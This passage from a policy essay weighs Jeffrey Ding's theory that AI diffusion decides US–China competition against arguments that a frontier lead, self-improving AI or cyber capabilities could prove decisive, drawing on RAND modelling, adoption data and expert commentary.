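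Others who share Ding's belief that adoption matters most disagree about who is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China "may already be years ahead" because it has rapidly put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard call China's whole approach "diffusion-forward". Their forthcoming paper is the subject of the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*.

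In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council set ambitious targets for AI devices and agents, with a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets show only what Beijing wants. They may also make it harder to measure how widely AI is used, because officials who have to meet them have a reason to count firms that have only tried a chatbot.

Surveys of current use are not much better. Ding told UBS that he would disregard a finding that 90% of the businesses in a sector use AI, since respondents exaggerate and interpret the question differently. American results vary greatly with the wording. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau found that just under 10% of firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services, while surveys of larger companies about any use of AI found shares several times as high. The Census figure has probably risen since,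 but we can't tell from it whether the United States is ahead of China unless somebody puts the same question to a similar range of Chinese firms.

Ding prefers to look at job advertisements for machine-learning engineers outside the technology industry and at how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) each sector uses. Both are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but neither is perfect. Ding notes that a badly designed system can use many tokens and achieve little.

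Ding's older evidence looks weakest on factories. In 2023 he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. In 2024 the International Federation of Robotics reported that China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 295 in the United States. These figures show that Chinese manufacturers can adopt an expensive technology quickly, and manufacturing is a much larger part of China's economy than of America's. But the figures do not establish which country is ahead in AI, because many of the robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI. Ding's case now depends more on services and small businesses, where cloud computing and digital records matter most.

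The spread of cheap Chinese models abroad further complicates the comparison. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and adapt, and Fortune (2026) reports that start-ups, universities and mid-sized firms around the world are adopting them. Fortune attributes the decision to publish partly to limited computing power and a smaller pool of profits at home, which fits Ding's point about weak demand from Chinese businesses.

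On Ding's theory, a technology benefits whoever uses it productively, so the popularity of these Chinese models does not by itself show that China is ahead in diffusion. If a machine shop in Ohio runs one, American productivity rises. The models help China's position only if Chinese firms use them more widely or more effectively than others do. Chinese firms might do so, since a free model suits a business that is reluctant to pay for a subscription.

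The American lead is clearest in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms about 10%. He adds that the United States is far ahead in the scale of its AI data centres, and that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and the energy to run them.

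Companies need computing capacity to run models for their customers as well as to train them, so a shortage can slow adoption. Ding gives three reasons why Chinese laboratories invest less than American ones: restricted access to advanced chips, less money, and weak demand from businesses, which he considers perhaps the most important. If he is right about demand, China's problem lies in its own firms and skills, as his theory predicts. But if chips are the main constraint, the American export controls he criticises as a distraction are slowing Chinese adoption and protecting the American lead he describes.

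### Could China catch up through size alone?

In the same roundtable, Kang argues that China can match the United States without being nearly as efficient. China has four times the population, so its total output would equal America's once its income per head reached a quarter of America's.

Kang also challenges Ding with a figure from Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity. This suggests that China did not simply add more workers and machines. Ding's reply does not address the figure. However, the figure covers a period when China was recovering from central planning and copying methods that richer countries had already perfected, so it may not be a good guide to the next thirty years.

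Ding again answers the population argument by measuring power by size and efficiency together. A government with a huge, poor population has to spend much of its revenue on welfare and domestic security, which leaves less for influence abroad. He adds that China's economy is about 65% the size of America's, while Japan's reached 71% at its peak, and that China is even further behind in efficiency. China has four times as many people as America, so its income per head is about 16% of America's, and it has not reached Kang's threshold either.

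But this does not show that Kang's threshold is wrong. Even if the United States stays ahead in AI, China could reach a quarter of American income per head by continuing to adopt technologies already common elsewhere. Its economy would then be as large as America's but not the most productive, which it would have to be for an economic power transition as Ding defines it. That distinction matters less to a defence ministry, because a government can buy many ships and missiles from a very large economy even if the average worker is not especially productive. Beckley's battle records suggest, though, that countries with productive economies fight better.

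## Could more capable AI make being first decisive?

Ding's confidence in the United States rests on the assumption that AI will spread much as electricity and the computer did. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 interview on EIG's podcast The New Bazaar, he said that people in American national security mainly object that AI is different. They think AI systems will start to build better AI systems and progress will suddenly accelerate. The leading country would then have something like a hundred million programmers able to carry out cyberattacks, and it would matter little that a rival had put older AI into more hospitals and factories.

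The objection is strong because it addresses the cause of the historical delays. A dynamo could not redesign a factory or train its engineers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, so it could plan the new factory, write its software and train the staff. It could also work on its own successor, so a country that had AGI a few months early could extend its lead in that time.

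### When would an early lead last?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate rivals who cannot catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), describing an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In the RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks the narrower question of when a temporary lead in AGI would turn into an economic gap that the follower could not close.

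Sytsma models a leader and a follower who differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Copying tends to close the gaps. But wide use generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology is easier to put to use. If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use. The two λ terms are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λ terms are 0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In another, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are 0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead keeps growing even though rivals copy quickly.

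Ding could accept much of that second scenario, since the leader stays ahead by using its AI widely. Scarce hardware would not necessarily hold the leader back, because it could spend its extra income on chips and data centres. The scenario that threatens Ding's theory is one where better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap grows by itself. In Sytsma's model, the lead then grows whatever the other values are.

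Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of values. The lead kept growing in about four-fifths of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of the simulations that reached that gap.

These shares shouldn't be read as odds, because roughly five-eighths of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. Sytsma drew the quality gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The model also leaves out most of the friction in Ding's theory, because it treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human workers and assumes that firms can deploy it reliably. It further assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, although a country that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that changing this last assumption could turn endless divergence into a very large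 but finite gap.

The simulations are more useful for showing why the cause of a lead matters. Sytsma tested a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then made a strong effort to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military dominance.

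### A toy calculation

A simple calculation, which does not come from Ding, illustrates where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country's usable power from AI is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them well.

| | Capability | Adoption | Usable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.8 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Leader at first | 1.0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Leader after a modest advance | 1.6 | 20% | 0.32 |
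| Leader after a large advance | 4.0 | 20% | 0.80 |

The follower is ahead at first, as Ding would expect, because it uses slightly worse AI twice as widely. The leader matches the follower's usable power when its capability reaches 1.6, and has two and a half times as much at 4.0. But if the follower copies the advance and gets back to 80% of the leader's capability, its usable power rises to 3.2 × 40%, or 1.28, compared with the leader's 0.8.

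So a breakthrough can outweigh adoption if it is large enough and rivals cannot copy it soon. The calculation also assumes that power grows in proportion to the number of users, which is doubtful for some military uses.

### AI could do the engineers' work

Ding explains differences in adoption mostly by skill infrastructure. As an example of the skill he looks for, he described to UBS a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work. AI agents can now do much of this. If a small manufacturer can use agents to adapt software, the number of engineers trained at local colleges matters less. China would also gain from this, and the American advantage in engineers would shrink.

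Ding had already conceded part of this point. He told The New Bazaar that as agents improve, adoption may depend more on communicating well with them, and that creativity and the humanities could matter alongside engineering.

The best reply is that writing code is only part of the job. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Sytsma finds that when AI can replace people only imperfectly, each increase in its use adds less to output than the one before, although a lasting lead is still possible.

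Better agents may take over some of the checking too. The obstacles inside companies look likely to last longer. Ding told UBS that a firm needs common standards for how its departments structure and update their data before AI can use it. An agent could write those standards quickly, but the departments would still have to agree to follow them.

### Adoption could take years instead of decades

Electricity needed new wires and motors, but AI reaches most offices through computers they already own. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a spring 2026 opinion piece for the Asia Society, Graylin reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has passed 100 million daily users. Smartphones are a precedent for such speed, having gone from 10% to 50% adoption in four years, according to figures Sytsma uses.

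In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument similar to Ding's and give reasons to expect slower change. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, even though both changed the world. In World Bank slides of the same name, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it, such as a code editor. People then have to start using the products and, later, adapt to them. A high test score shows progress only in the first stage, and Narayanan sees a big gap between models and useful products.

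Doubao's popularity is consistent with this account, because millions of people can start using a chatbot while their employers work much as before. A laboratory can adopt a chatbot in a day, but it can't run experiments faster until it has more equipment or staff.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a gradual start. AI's effects could arrive slowly at first and still depart from the historical pattern later. That is right as a matter of logic, and today's bottlenecks may not last. An AI system that could run a laboratory's robots would remove some of them.

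Fast adoption alone would not refute Ding's theory, because the countries that used AI best would still gain the most, only sooner. But adoption could then account for less of the difference between countries. If both countries in the toy calculation reached 80% adoption, the one with the better models would be ahead.

### Some military uses need few users

A state can use AI to attack a rival's computers without adopting it widely. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told Rodriguez that AI will probably spread fastest in cyberwarfare, because operations there take place entirely on computers and already move at machine speed.

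In spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, drew a lot of attention for its cybersecurity skills, and some people took it as proof that the United States was winning. Graylin replies that any such advantage is very short-lived, because newer tests found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was just as capable.

This weakens the case for a lasting monopoly, but it also challenges the expectation, which Ding and Dafoe drew from the history of electricity, that military effects will take decades. An attacker who needs only access to a model could start using it soon after its release.

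Diffusion still matters for defense. An attacker can choose one weak network, while a defender has to protect utilities, hospitals and small firms that may be slow to update their software. A country that had spread good security practice widely would be harder to hurt. Treating a cyber lead as decisive is also dangerous, because a government whose networks failed might still have nuclear weapons. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

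Armed forces can also be slow to use their own country's best models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model to prepare for the 2026 operations in Iran. If so, the delay was far longer than the two- or three-month lead he thinks American models have over Chinese ones.

The same operations are also evidence against a slow transformation. Lawfare argues that AI is not spreading through the military as it does through the private sector. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Commanders evidently found the model too useful to stop using, even though it was old. This is evidence that armed forces can adopt AI within a few years of its invention, but not much evidence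 that they need the newest model.

### AI could speed up AI research

Earlier general-purpose technologies helped their own improvement only a little. Factories used electricity to make better motors, but people still had to design them. AI may be different if it can help design better AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a prediction that the American lead will soon grow rapidly because the United States is ahead in automating AI research, even though China appears to lead in diffusion. ChinaTalk calls this prediction reasonable but adds that Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improvement, with a different theory of how intelligence works.

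Nobody knows how large the effect would be. Sytsma draws on a 2025 estimate by Eth and Davidson that progress in AI software was equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. They think automated AI research could plausibly make this progress three to six times faster, which would mean a doubling every one or two months.

Only part of that speed-up would become a lead over rivals. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the advances. If research goes four times faster, that gives a self-reinforcing rate of about 0.5 a year, which sets the upper limit in the simulations. Both fractions are mostly guesswork, so the calculation illustrates what automated research could do if it works, and is not evidence that the acceleration has begun.

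Asked about the prospect of AI improving itself, Ding told The New Bazaar that commercial use would be messier than the theory of self-improvement suggests, because people would have to monitor and deploy the new systems and reorganise their work around them. This is a good argument about productivity, but it is weaker for AI research, which a few companies can reorganise without waiting for the rest of the economy, and for cyberattacks, which may need only the improved model.

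### How long before rivals catch up?

To be decisive, a lead has to last long enough for its holder to use it. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened export controls. He also points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones built a superintelligence. He doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly unless the advantage were decisive immediately.

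The nuclear comparison supports both sides. Sam Roggeveen notes in the Lowy Institute's article that the Second World War would have ended very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of a short lead depends partly on whether the country that has it is already at war, or willing to start one.

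The answer also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the follower in the toy calculation uses AI twice as widely but is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's models are only about 19% more capable at any moment, and the follower has more usable power. If capability doubles every month, the leader's models are eight times as capable, and the leader is far ahead. The two have equal usable power if capability doubles every three months. A gap of a few months is therefore reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. If capability grew at the rates Eth and Davidson give for software, the follower would still be ahead if it doubled every six months, but behind if it doubled every month or two.

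Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead. Companies can learn from a rival's published model or train their own on its answers, but they can't do either with a system the rival keeps for its own research. A company that copies a method also needs chips to run it at scale, and American firms have far more of them.

A rival must also want to catch up. According to War on the Rocks, little public evidence suggests that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat, and its policymakers care more about adoption. That may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

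### What Ding says about AGI

In his 2025 paper for RAND, Ding argued that the United States is preparing for the wrong race, because national security circles imagine a sprint of a few years, won by the first country to introduce AGI. He told the *South China Morning Post* in January 2026 that the real contest is a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, with no obvious finish line. He contrasted this with the hope of building an AGI with "God-like powers", a phrase he took from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

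Kahl and Mitre, who take the frontier seriously, partly agree with Ding. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they argue that being first to the frontier is not enough for victory. They describe at least five races with China, including one to innovate and others to adopt AI in the economy and in national security. Unlike Ding, they do not ask Washington to treat one race as the right one.

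Ding has since added accidents to his reasons for expecting slow adoption. He told UBS that safety fears held back nuclear power, and that a single prominent AI failure could set adoption back by years. More capable systems could make this worse, since people will trust them with more dangerous work. But a government that feared losing a war might accept more risk than an electricity company would.

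Ding is less certain about AGI than his marathon metaphor suggests. In his interview with The New Bazaar, he compared everyone who forecasts AI, including himself, to monkeys throwing darts. He relies on the history of similar technologies, while his critics rely on what they see inside the leading laboratories, and he said neither view was definitively right. He does not say in that interview or the one with UBS what would happen if AI took over the monitoring and reorganising he expects people to do, or how fast progress would have to be for him to give up the comparison with electricity.
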